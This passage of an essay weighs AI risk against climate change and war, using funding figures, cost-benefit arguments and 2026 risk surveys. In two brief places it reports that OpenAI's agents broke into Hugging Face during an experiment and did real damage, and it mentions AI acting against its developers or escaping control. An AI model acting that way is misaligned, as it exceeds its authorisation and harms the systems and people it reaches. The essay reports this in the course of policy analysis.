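- human oversight of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on AI's effects on society, and less for making AI smarter

The comparison works best where one action reduces both kinds of harm. Closing a coal plant cuts both air pollution and warming, but a filter on its chimney only cleans the air. Similarly, an auditor might find both a biased algorithm and a system that evades human control, whereas a better measure of patients' needs would fix the health algorithm but do nothing about loss of control. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their comparison is a good reason not to make people choose between the two, but not a reason to think that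 AI is as dangerous as climate change.

### Spending on each threat

The neglect argument is that an extra million dollars could achieve more against a threat few people work on than against one that many do, because cheap and effective measures may still be available. Climate change and nuclear weapons have had treaties, agencies and budgets for decades. But the spending figures are more mixed, and they depend heavily on what one counts.

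Philanthropy is the easiest to compare. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the main donors, gives figures that add up to roughly $540 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which accounts for $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some grants may appear twice. Donors gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion toward limiting climate change in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026*. That is about 20 to 35 times what AI safety received in 2025. If the 2026 forecast is right and climate giving stays level, the ratio will fall to between six and ten.

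Nuclear security is worse off than AI by this measure. Private donors gave it only tens of millions of dollars a year even before the MacArthur Foundation pulled out, and Ord says MacArthur had provided about 45% of the field's funding. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a fund of up to $10.2 million. AI safety donors gave about that much every week in 2025. A donor who wants to support a neglected cause therefore has a better case for nuclear security than for AI, although governments pay for a good deal of nuclear security work.

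Broader totals can make AI look far more neglected than it is. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) counted more than $2 trillion of climate finance in 2024, about 3,700 times the AI safety grants of 2025. But more than $1.2 trillion of it was private investment, and households spent $332 billion on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Much of this money goes to things that people would want anyway. The Indian government's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* also questions how the total was put together. Governments spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026), and counting that as money for reducing nuclear risk would be just as misleading. The AI figure leaves out the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves.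 Brauner and Chan warn that such funding can change with the market.

The neglect of AI is clearest in government. The main US government centre for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do its assigned work, so it has about 18% of what it needs. Climate Policy Initiative says that climate finance must reach at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, and the 2024 total was about a third of that. Both estimates come from organisations that want more spending, but they suggest that work on a threat can receive enormous sums and still be seriously underfunded.

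### AI as a cause of other disasters

AI could also do much of its harm through other global threats. A computer science professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) warns that AI could hack early warning systems and lead people to start a nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* includes the use of AI in military decision-making among its five threats, and this threat is partly a danger of war.

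Ord describes how this could work for biological weapons. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. If one person in a million would try, the chance that at least one such person is among 10,000 capable people is about 1%, rising to about 63% among a million. Biotechnology was already becoming easier to use before language models, and Ord thinks the models speed this up unless developers remove their dangerous abilities.

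These connections make it unclear which threat a death should count under. The Lancet Commission counts an AI-designed pathogen under the malicious use of AI and lists natural pandemics separately. Ord's list has an entry for engineered pandemics, whether or not their makers use AI. The same outbreak would therefore raise the rank of AI on the commission's list and of engineered pandemics on Ord's.

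Older military software raises the same difficulty. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. All 31 died in a war but might have lived if the systems had worked properly, so their deaths can be attributed to either war or software.

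When AI adds to another threat, it is more useful to ask how much the risk would fall without AI than to count the whole risk under both. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next decade is 1% without help from AI and 1.5% with it. Counting the full 1.5% under both AI and pandemics gives 3%, twice the real risk. AI adds half a percentage point, so safeguards on AI models could remove at most that much. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA could lower the other 1% as well, because they would also stop some of the people who don't use AI. The links between threats are a strong reason to keep AI from helping people make pathogens and to protect nuclear warning systems from it, but a weaker reason to rank AI above pandemics or nuclear war, since much of the harm would remain without AI.

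## The view that smaller AI risks warrant policy whatever the ranking

People who think smaller AI risks warrant policy may rank AI anywhere among the world's dangers. They judge a law against voice-cloning fraud by its effect on fraud, and a safety standard for hospital software by its effect on faulty software.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure is warranted if it prevents more harm than it costs.
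2. Both amounts depend on the measure and on the harm it deals with.
3. A larger threat elsewhere does not by itself change either amount.
4. So a larger threat elsewhere does not remove the warrant for the measure.

Governments have long reasoned this way about other dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that American meatpackers in the late nineteenth century and aviation companies in the early twentieth competed partly by neglecting safety. They argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor practice. The wars of the twentieth century killed far more people than bad meat or plane crashes did, but that was not a good reason to leave either industry unregulated.

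Premise 1 is close to American regulatory practice. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to show that the benefits of a major regulation outweigh its costs. Agencies do not have to show that the hazard is worse than war. The costs must include everything people lose through the measure, such as freedoms and useful products that never reach the market. Passing the test shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. If one rule costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of fraud, while another costs $2 million and prevents $29 million, both pass, but a government should choose the cheaper one.

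Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. The words "by itself" matter because a larger threat can change the calculation if both threats compete for the same money, or if the measure reduces or worsens the larger threat. A threat that could kill everyone would also cut short the benefits of other measures, though this matters little for a rule that prevents fraud within the year. An opponent of the measure has to show a link of this kind, not just that a worse threat exists.

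### The appeal to worse problems

Opponents of policy on smaller AI risks often point to a bigger problem, such as answering a proposed rule on cloned voices with "What about nuclear war?" Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, describes rejecting an argument by pointing to a more serious problem as the fallacy of relative privation, or the "not as bad as" fallacy. Her example is a listener's text message to a radio programme about President Trump's plan to ban some flavours of vape pods: "What about guns?" If the listener meant that vaping should wait until there was gun control, Bowell thinks the message also set up a false dilemma, because there are surely enough resources to tackle both. But she finds this reading uncharitable, since the listener may only have been complaining about the lack of action on guns.

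The question about nuclear war is ambiguous in the same way. It fails as a reason to drop the rule on cloned voices, because it gives no information about how much fraud the rule would prevent or what the rule would cost. It may be right as a complaint that governments neglect nuclear war, and a supporter of the rule can agree.

Bowell's story of two brothers shows how a fair complaint can lead to a bad conclusion. Billy's father tells him to tidy his room before football practice. Billy refuses, because Bobby's room is just as bad and Bobby has already gone out. If the father favours Bobby, he has treated Billy unfairly, but Billy's room still needs tidying. Likewise, if governments fuss over AI while neglecting climate change, that is a fault in their priorities and a reason to do more about climate change, but it does not weaken the case for acting on AI fraud.

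Unfairness is sometimes a good reason to refuse. In another of Bowell's examples, a manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend but spares Rowan, who has a hockey final. Taylor can reasonably object, because either of them could do the work and the question is who should. An AI company could make a similar objection if it had to audit its hiring software while firms whose human recruiters discriminated just as much did not. That would be a reason to extend the audits, or to ask why software should get special treatment. But the company's objection compares two similar harms, so it doesn't support the argument that discrimination can wait because war is worse.

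Bowell also gives an example of a good appeal to a worse problem. In March 2020 the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments did not treat the climate crisis with the same urgency as the coronavirus. The virus had killed just over 3,000 people by then, he wrote, while air pollution killed seven million a year. He argued that the response to the virus proved governments could act quickly, and that they should do the same about climate change without doing less about the virus. Bowell thinks this argument works because the two crises are similar enough and climate change is at least as serious.

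Her reconstruction of Jones's argument assumes that if governments can take serious action against one threat, they should take at least as much against any worse one. This premise is too strong, because it holds only if the action would do as much good against the worse threat. A government that knows how to stop a virus but not an asteroid should spend more on the virus, even if the asteroid would be deadlier. The death toll Jones cited also shows the risk of ranking threats by the harm they have done so far, since the virus went on to kill more than 1.2 million people in the United States alone.

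The appeal to worse problems is stronger when resources really are fixed. Bowell discusses people who opposed COVID-19 restrictions by asking, "What about the economy?" She argues that governments did not have to choose between saving lives and protecting livelihoods, since they could do a good deal of both, but that many workers did have to choose. Someone without sick leave might have had to go to work and risk infection, or stay home and be unable to pay for food.

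A foundation with a set annual budget, or a ministry with only a few lawyers, is more like that worker than like a government that can raise taxes or borrow. Any hour or dollar it spends on AI fraud can't go to nuclear war. The appeal can then succeed as an argument about priority. Bowell's remark that there are surely enough resources for both vaping and guns therefore needs checking in each case. Banks would bear most of the cost of checking for cloned voices, and they were not going to spend that money on arms control, but passing the law that requires the checks would take some of a parliament's time.

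### Dividing a fixed budget

Even with a fixed budget, the larger threat should not always get everything. Suppose a government has 100 units of money to divide between two unrelated threats. If it does nothing, the large threat will do 1,000 units of harm and the small one 100. Spending *x* on a threat that would do *L* units of harm leaves

*L* × exp(−*x*/20)

Every additional 14 or so units of money spent halves the remaining harm, so each unit prevents less harm than the one before.

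| Spent on large threat | Spent on small threat | Harm left from large | Harm left from small | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 107 |
| 73 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| 50 | 50 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

The best split gives about 73 units to the large threat and 27 to the small one. This leaves less than half as much harm as giving everything to the large threat, because the 27 units prevent 74 units of harm from the small threat while harm from the large threat rises by only 19.

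Each unit of money should go where it prevents the most harm. At the start, one unit prevents about 50 units of harm from the large threat and only about five from the small one, so the large threat should come first. After about 46 units (20 times the natural logarithm of 10), spending has reduced the large threat from 1,000 to 100, the same size as the small one, and the next unit does equally well on either. The government should then spend 27 of the remaining 54 units on each threat, which brings the large threat's share to 73.

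If the whole budget is below about 46 units, it runs out before the threats become equal, so all of it should go to the large one. With 40 units, for example, that leaves 235 units of harm, while moving ten of them to the small threat would leave 284. The objector is right about this case. Paying for a measure against the small threat out of this budget would be a mistake, even though the measure would prevent almost five times its cost.

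The threshold also rises with the gap between the threats. It is 46 units if one is ten times larger, 92 if a hundred times larger, and 138 if a thousand times larger. Someone who thinks that extinction from AI, or nuclear war, is a thousand times worse than AI fraud could therefore give all 100 units to the larger threat without making an arithmetic error.

However, this assumes that money works equally well against both threats. If it took more than ten times as much money to halve the harm from the large threat, the first unit of money would do more good against the small one. The curve also may not fall smoothly, because half a treaty or half a warning system may achieve nothing.

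If the government can choose the size of its budget, the concession no longer applies, because the size of the large threat doesn't affect how much spending the small one warrants. Suppose the government measures money and harm in the same units, and keeps spending on each threat until one more unit of money would prevent only one unit of harm. It will spend about 78 units on the large threat and 32 on the small one. If the large threat becomes ten times worse, spending on it rises to about 124 units, but spending on the small threat stays at 32.

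### A case without a forecast of catastrophe

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument for focusing policy on ordinary AI harms. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because new methods have to be turned into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. On this view, the harm from AI comes mostly from how people use it. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor write, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, lost jobs and a declining free press matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios.

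They also reject basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events to draw on and no precise model, so their numbers are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events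 that nobody can know in advance.

The asteroid is an awkward example for anyone who wants to put speculative risks aside, because a risk that may turn out to be zero may also turn out to be very large, and a government may have to prepare before it knows which. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks speculative and then give them low priority, or that they need not prepare for dangers that are not immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty, so the two sides mainly disagree about what else governments should do in the meantime.

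They propose starting with "no regret" policies, which should help whichever side is right about the future of AI. Examples include transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They prefer to put defences close to where the harm happens. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so controls on the model would either block legitimate uses or miss the criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message, so email fraud can warrant these measures without warranting controls on the model.

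Premise 3 is harder to defend for measures that don't fit the no-regret description. Narayanan and Kapoor think that openly released models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but admit that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful models to a few companies has the opposite effects. The larger threat does change the value of these measures, because they affect that threat. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow with open models, because nobody can recall a model once others have copies.

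In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's risks justified "extraordinary" government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe three features of such action: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them, and it bypasses the normal political process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order banning a model would have all three, while paying hospitals to find their own security flaws would have none.

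They also concede that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their evidence for slow change is therefore a poor reason to expect fraud or cyberattacks to grow slowly, which strengthens the case for early policy on these smaller risks. They recommend that governments should help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to test their defences, and that governments should improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But they admit that the US government has done little of this, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. A measure that seems to pass the test in premise 1 can still fail it if nobody can carry the measure out. Resilience also interests people who do not doubt the catastrophic risks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes it a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

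The replies to Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly about their forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls for urgent work on governance and alignment, and thinks that their first essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that badly behaved systems will fail early tests, long before anyone trusts them with important decisions, but OpenAI's agents did real damage while still part of an experiment.

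None of this weakens the case for policy on ordinary harms. The AI Futures Project disputes six theses, including slow adoption and limits on the speed of AI progress, but the claim that discrimination or fraud deserves a response is not among them. A law reviewer for Jotwell notes that readers might use the essay to argue against regulation in general, but says its argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. The reviewer also expects readers to misinterpret the word "normal", though in a constructive way.

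### What cost-benefit analysis can justify

Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to the largest risks. They ask how much the US government should spend to prevent a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people. Many longtermists argue for such spending because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They set out to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than the government does now.

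They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion, and assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, which is more than five in nine because the world has fewer than nine billion. If Americans are as likely to die in it as anyone else, the programme would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

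They price this using the value of a statistical life, which US agencies estimate from what people pay to reduce small risks of death or accept for dangerous work. At $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so it would exceed the cost even if future generations counted for nothing.

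The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible versions of the present world and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, but neither number comes from data. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if it achieved only half the assumed reduction. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it would pass even then.

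AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in programme items that Shulman and Thornley price. Most of the rest is for detecting and fighting pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. That is a low bar for anyone who takes Ord's estimates seriously. Someone who thinks the risk is zero will say the money achieves nothing, and the calculation can't settle that disagreement.

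Shulman and Thornley have a much firmer argument for the pandemic measures, because these would also prevent smaller disasters. Economists put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to invented probabilities doesn't apply here, because the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Governments could make a similar case for measures against AI fraud and cyberattacks, which already happen often enough to estimate their frequency. Any protection against a catastrophe would be an additional benefit.

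Cost-benefit analysis also sets a limit on spending. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, although a group of countries could reasonably share the cost. They also expect returns to fall steeply, partly because each measure makes the others less useful. If an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread, and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 points if an early-warning system has already halved the second.

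The analysis gives little support to refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save only a small share of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay, out of moral commitment, for the sake of future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

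## Which threats are nearer in time

People who put war and climate change ahead of AI often say that those threats are nearer. Three large risk-perception surveys published in 2026, an assessment by the US intelligence agencies and the record of harm so far are relevant to that claim. The surveys ask people to rank or rate threats but do not collect probabilities that anyone could check later.

### Three surveys of global threats

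For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,302 people in its network of academics, executives, officials and other decision-makers between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Each chose one of 33 risks as the most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also scored the likely severity of the risks from 1 to 7 over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth in the vote on 2026. By average severity, it ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

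The United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries for its second *Global Risk Report*, published on 15 September 2026. The respondents came from governments, international organisations, business, civil society and academia, and answered between 19 February and 24 April. They rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks, how soon each might happen and how ready international institutions were for it. Failure to act on climate change ranked first for importance. Large-scale war ranked fourth for importance and fifth for imminence, and 36% of respondents expected it within a year.

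AI ranked just outside the top ten for importance in the United Nations' survey. It came 12th, five places higher than in the first survey in 2024, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), but 11th according to the Indian newspaper Sakal's *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026).

The third survey comes from the French insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), dated 15 October, experts put AI and big data at the top for the first time, with climate change second. The public put climate change first and AI second. According to the French magazine L'ADN (2026), Ipsos questioned 4,345 experts in 62 countries and territories and 24,000 adults in 19 countries between 14 May and 24 June. Each person picked five risks out of twenty and ranked them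 by their potential impact over the next five to ten years.

| Survey and question | AI | War | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: likeliest cause of a global crisis in 2026 (33 risks) | 8th | 2nd | 3rd |
| World Economic Forum: severity over two years | 30th | 5th | 4th |
| World Economic Forum: severity over ten years | 5th | Below 10th | 1st |
| United Nations: importance (28 risks) | 11th or 12th | 4th | 1st |
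| AXA experts: impact over five to ten years (20 risks) | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| AXA public: impact over five to ten years | 2nd | 7th | 1st |

The war and climate columns each combine different labels. The war column includes "state-based armed conflict", "large-scale war" and AXA's broader "geopolitical instability", which also covers trade disputes and sanctions. The climate column includes extreme weather, inaction on climate change and climate change itself.

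Only the United Nations asked directly how soon each threat might cause harm. The World Economic Forum's severity scores and AXA's rankings measure how much harm a threat might cause within a set period, not when in that period it would come. Respondents could therefore rank another threat first in the AXA survey and still believe that war is the nearer danger.

### The rise from 30th to 5th

The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years, partly because of how the Forum added up the answers. For 2026 it counted one vote per person. AI got 4% of the votes, or about 50, and cyber insecurity came ninth with 3%, or about 40, so a dozen people could have reversed their order.

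For the longer periods the Forum averaged everybody's scores, which favours risks that most people take fairly seriously. Suppose that 10 people out of 100 give a risk the top score of 7 and the rest give it a 2. Its average is 2.5, well below the average of a second risk that everyone scores at 4. But if those 10 people also name the first risk as their top risk, it gets ten votes, and the second might get none. AI may be like the first risk, in that a few people already fear it a great deal but most don't expect it to do much harm before 2028.

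The rise from 30th to fifth is better evidence about timing. Someone who expects most of the harm from AI to come after 2028 would give it a low score over two years and a higher one over ten. The hypothetical threat B in the first section follows the same pattern, since it is unlikely at first and more likely later. But the ten-year score covers the whole decade, so it doesn't show whether people expect the harm in 2029 or in 2035.

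A risk's rank can also change because other risks change. Armed conflict drops out of the top ten over the longer period, but the only risk the Forum reports that respondents expected to become less severe was geoeconomic confrontation, such as the use of sanctions and trade restrictions as weapons. Armed conflict apparently drops because respondents expect several other risks to get worse faster, not because they expect it to become less severe.

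The World Economic Forum suggests two explanations for AI's low rank among risks over the next two years. Respondents may see the harm as relatively distant, or they may see it as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity ranked sixth. Someone worried about smaller AI risks such as deepfakes and automated hacking could score both of those high and AI low, because they already cover the worry. If the second explanation is right, some of the nearest threats in the survey are partly AI risks, even though AI itself ranks near the bottom.

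The respondents were also more optimistic about technological risks than about other kinds of risk, over both two and ten years. For technological risks, 32% expected calm or stable conditions over two years, and 18% did over ten. Although the respondents ranked AI fifth over ten years, they were on the whole gloomier about the environment, where nearly three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy decade.

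### The 36% who expect a large-scale war

The United Nations' figure for war is based on when respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). It is not a forecast that a world war will break out within a year. A war already under way could affect that many people without spreading. Sakal explains to its Indian readers how a distant war raises the price of imported oil, then of transport, and then of nearly everything else.

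The survey's timing probably raised the figure too. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026, nine days after the fieldwork began. Most people must have answered while that war was in the news.

The 36% figure is the share of respondents who expect war within a year, not the probability of war. That share could rise from 0% to 100% if every respondent's estimate of the chance rose from 40% to 60%. Treating 36% as a yearly chance also fits poorly with the survey's other result. A 36% chance every year would give about a 96% chance over seven years (1 − 0.64⁷), but 76% of respondents expected war by then.

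Despite its headline, allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports that respondents rated climate inaction as more important than war. War was the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparation. It rose 16 places for imminence, the largest rise of any risk, but four other risks still ranked as more imminent.

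Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) does not list AI among the threats that rose most in imminence. Financial crisis and supply chain collapse each rose 12 places, and a breakdown of cybersecurity rose seven. AI could contribute to such a breakdown, so this result fits the World Economic Forum's second reading, in which people classify the near-term harm from AI as a different risk.

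The same respondents thought international institutions were badly prepared for technological threats. AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th out of 28 for preparedness, and cybersecurity breakdown ranked 26th. If the respondents are right, a later date for AI harm is less reassuring than it seems, because governments have more preparation to do before then.

### What these rankings cannot show

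The surveys measure people's beliefs, which may be wrong. The United Nations describes its report as a snapshot of perceptions, not a prediction. Nobody can score the answers afterwards, because ranking AI 30th does not predict any specific event. The next section covers forecasts with dates and probabilities, which can be scored.

AXA's own staff made up 89% of the experts in its survey, or nearly 3,900 people, and the remaining 480 or so came from its professional networks. The headline "experts put AI first" therefore mostly reflects the views of one company's employees, although it suggests a panel of scientists. Insurance staff see claims for fraud, floods and cyberattacks, so their opinion of those risks is useful, but they have no obvious advantage in judging whether AI could escape human control.

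AXA also changed the panel and the list of risks in 2026, so L'ADN advises caution about changes in rank. AI's rise from fourth to first among the experts may partly reflect different people choosing from a different list. AI had also jumped from 14th to fourth in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed there for three years.

The way a list divides threats can change their ranking even if nobody changes their mind. If 40 out of 100 people in a survey fear climate change most, 35 fear AI most and 25 fear war most, climate change comes first. If the survey instead lists floods and heat separately, and each gets 20 of the climate votes, AI comes first and war second. The World Economic Forum's list has several environmental entries, including extreme weather, pollution, loss of biodiversity and "critical change to Earth systems". It has one entry for AI, but lists misinformation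 and cyber insecurity separately. Dividing the entries differently could move climate change or AI by several places.

A threat can also fall in a ranking while concern about it stays the same. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos makes this point about climate change, which lost first place among AXA's experts because the survey forces people to choose between threats. The World Economic Forum's survey also scores the severity of each risk. Every environmental risk had a lower average severity score for the next two years than in the previous survey, so people were less worried about the near future of the environment, not just more worried about something else.

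Concern about global risks follows the news. Before 2026, climate change had lost first place among AXA's experts only once, in 2020, when pandemics replaced it. By 2026, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had brought energy risks back up to fifth. In the United Nations survey, concern about pandemics and biological threats fell more than concern about any other risk, although much of the fear about advanced AI is that it could help someone make a pathogen. A low rank may mean that people have forgotten a danger, and allAfrica notes that threats that get less attention often lose funding too.

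All of the fieldwork ended before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents surveyed in October might well rank AI higher because of the break-in, but that wouldn't show how soon AI could cause a catastrophe.

Global averages hide large differences between regions. AXA's European experts ranked geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. The European public ranked geopolitical instability second, while the public worldwide ranked it seventh. In the United Nations survey, AI was among the top ten risks in Europe and North America, and worries about it grew in East and South-East Asia. If a government used such surveys to set its priorities, those priorities would depend on whom it surveyed.

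### The harms people had in mind

The people who chose AI in AXA's survey worried most about human rights, misuse of data and bias, followed by jobs and the difficulty of knowing how an algorithm reached a decision. Among people under 35, jobs came first. So AI topped the experts' list mostly because of smaller AI risks, which makes its ranking poor evidence that experts consider AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

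The survey is somewhat better evidence for policy on smaller AI risks. Only 9% of the experts who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. The worldwide figure was 7% in 2023, so it has hardly changed even though the European Union has since passed its AI Act. Among people under 35, 37% thought the authorities were prepared, compared with 21% of those aged 55 and over. Among both experts and the public, 85% believed that better prevention could wholly or partly avoid the risks they feared.

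Of the experts who ranked AI among the five most important threats of the next decade, 54% called it a rapidly emerging risk and 46% did not. This is another reason not to assume that a highly ranked threat is near.

### The US intelligence assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its *Annual Threat Assessment* in March. Unlike the surveys, it comes from agencies that have secret information and a legal duty to report to Congress. It covers mainly the coming year, and only threats to the United States.

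The agencies listed their top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not among them, and one likely reason is the scale of current harm. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the 12 months to September 2025, and no AI system has caused comparable harm in the United States.

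Yet AI gets its own section, in a technology chapter that also covers quantum computing. The agencies wrote that these technologies bring new risks that need "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". They also said that it is essential for humans to keep control of the machines, and that military and intelligence uses should be carefully engineered to reduce the risk from autonomy before they are widely deployed. This is close to the distinction between priority and warrant, because the agencies ranked other dangers higher for the coming year but still wanted protection against AI risks to start now.

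In their introduction, the agencies say that attention to a near-term threat may help to head off greater ones later. They apply this to missiles, too. Their report is otherwise about the next twelve months, but it includes a forecast for 2035, by which time they expect the number of missiles that can reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000.

The AI section gives only limited support for AI safety rules, though, because much of it is about staying ahead of China, which the agencies call the most capable competitor, and about where companies make advanced chips. Falling behind China is a different kind of threat from fraud or loss of control, and the two can require opposite policies. A government worried about China may want its companies to develop AI faster.

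Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the new US intelligence report than in the 2024 and 2025 editions. The agencies now treat AI less as a separate threat and more as something that affects all the others, from cyberattacks to the choice of targets in war. Its absence from the list of top concerns is therefore less significant, since an AI-assisted cyberattack by a rival state, for example, would count under competition between major powers.

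The agencies' omissions may reflect politics as well as evidence. In 2024 officials spoke at length to Congress about AI and election interference, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of it in 2026, after the Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The contents page has no entry for climate change either. Extreme weather comes up as an indirect cause of migration, because it damages the economies and food supplies of poor countries. The lack of a chapter on AI-made propaganda or climate change doesn't prove that the harm is distant.

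### The harm so far

War has the clearest record of the three. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the Second World War, according to figures from the Peace Research Institute Oslo that the US agencies cite. There were about 129,000 battle-related deaths, which excludes people who died later from hunger or disease. Since the end of the Cold War, only 2021, 2022 and 2023 had more battle-related deaths.

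Deaths from climate change are harder to count because it usually kills by making floods, heatwaves and crop failures worse, and researchers have to estimate how many of the victims would otherwise have lived. The Lancet Commission estimates that holding warming to about 1.8°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years of life by 2100. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that is about 25 million a year. If each death meant the loss of 40 healthy years, the yearly loss would equal about 640,000 deaths, or about five times the battle deaths of 2024. Most of the losses would probably come in later decades, so this rough figure doesn't measure today's harm. It also leaves out the damage that would occur even at 1.8°C.

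The known deaths linked to AI are far fewer, and the worst cases happened in war. The 2026 strikes on the Iranian school and the Ukrainian petrol station together killed as many as 183 people, or about 0.14% of the battle deaths in 2024. Even this figure may overstate AI's role, because armies bombed schools and petrol stations long before they had AI.

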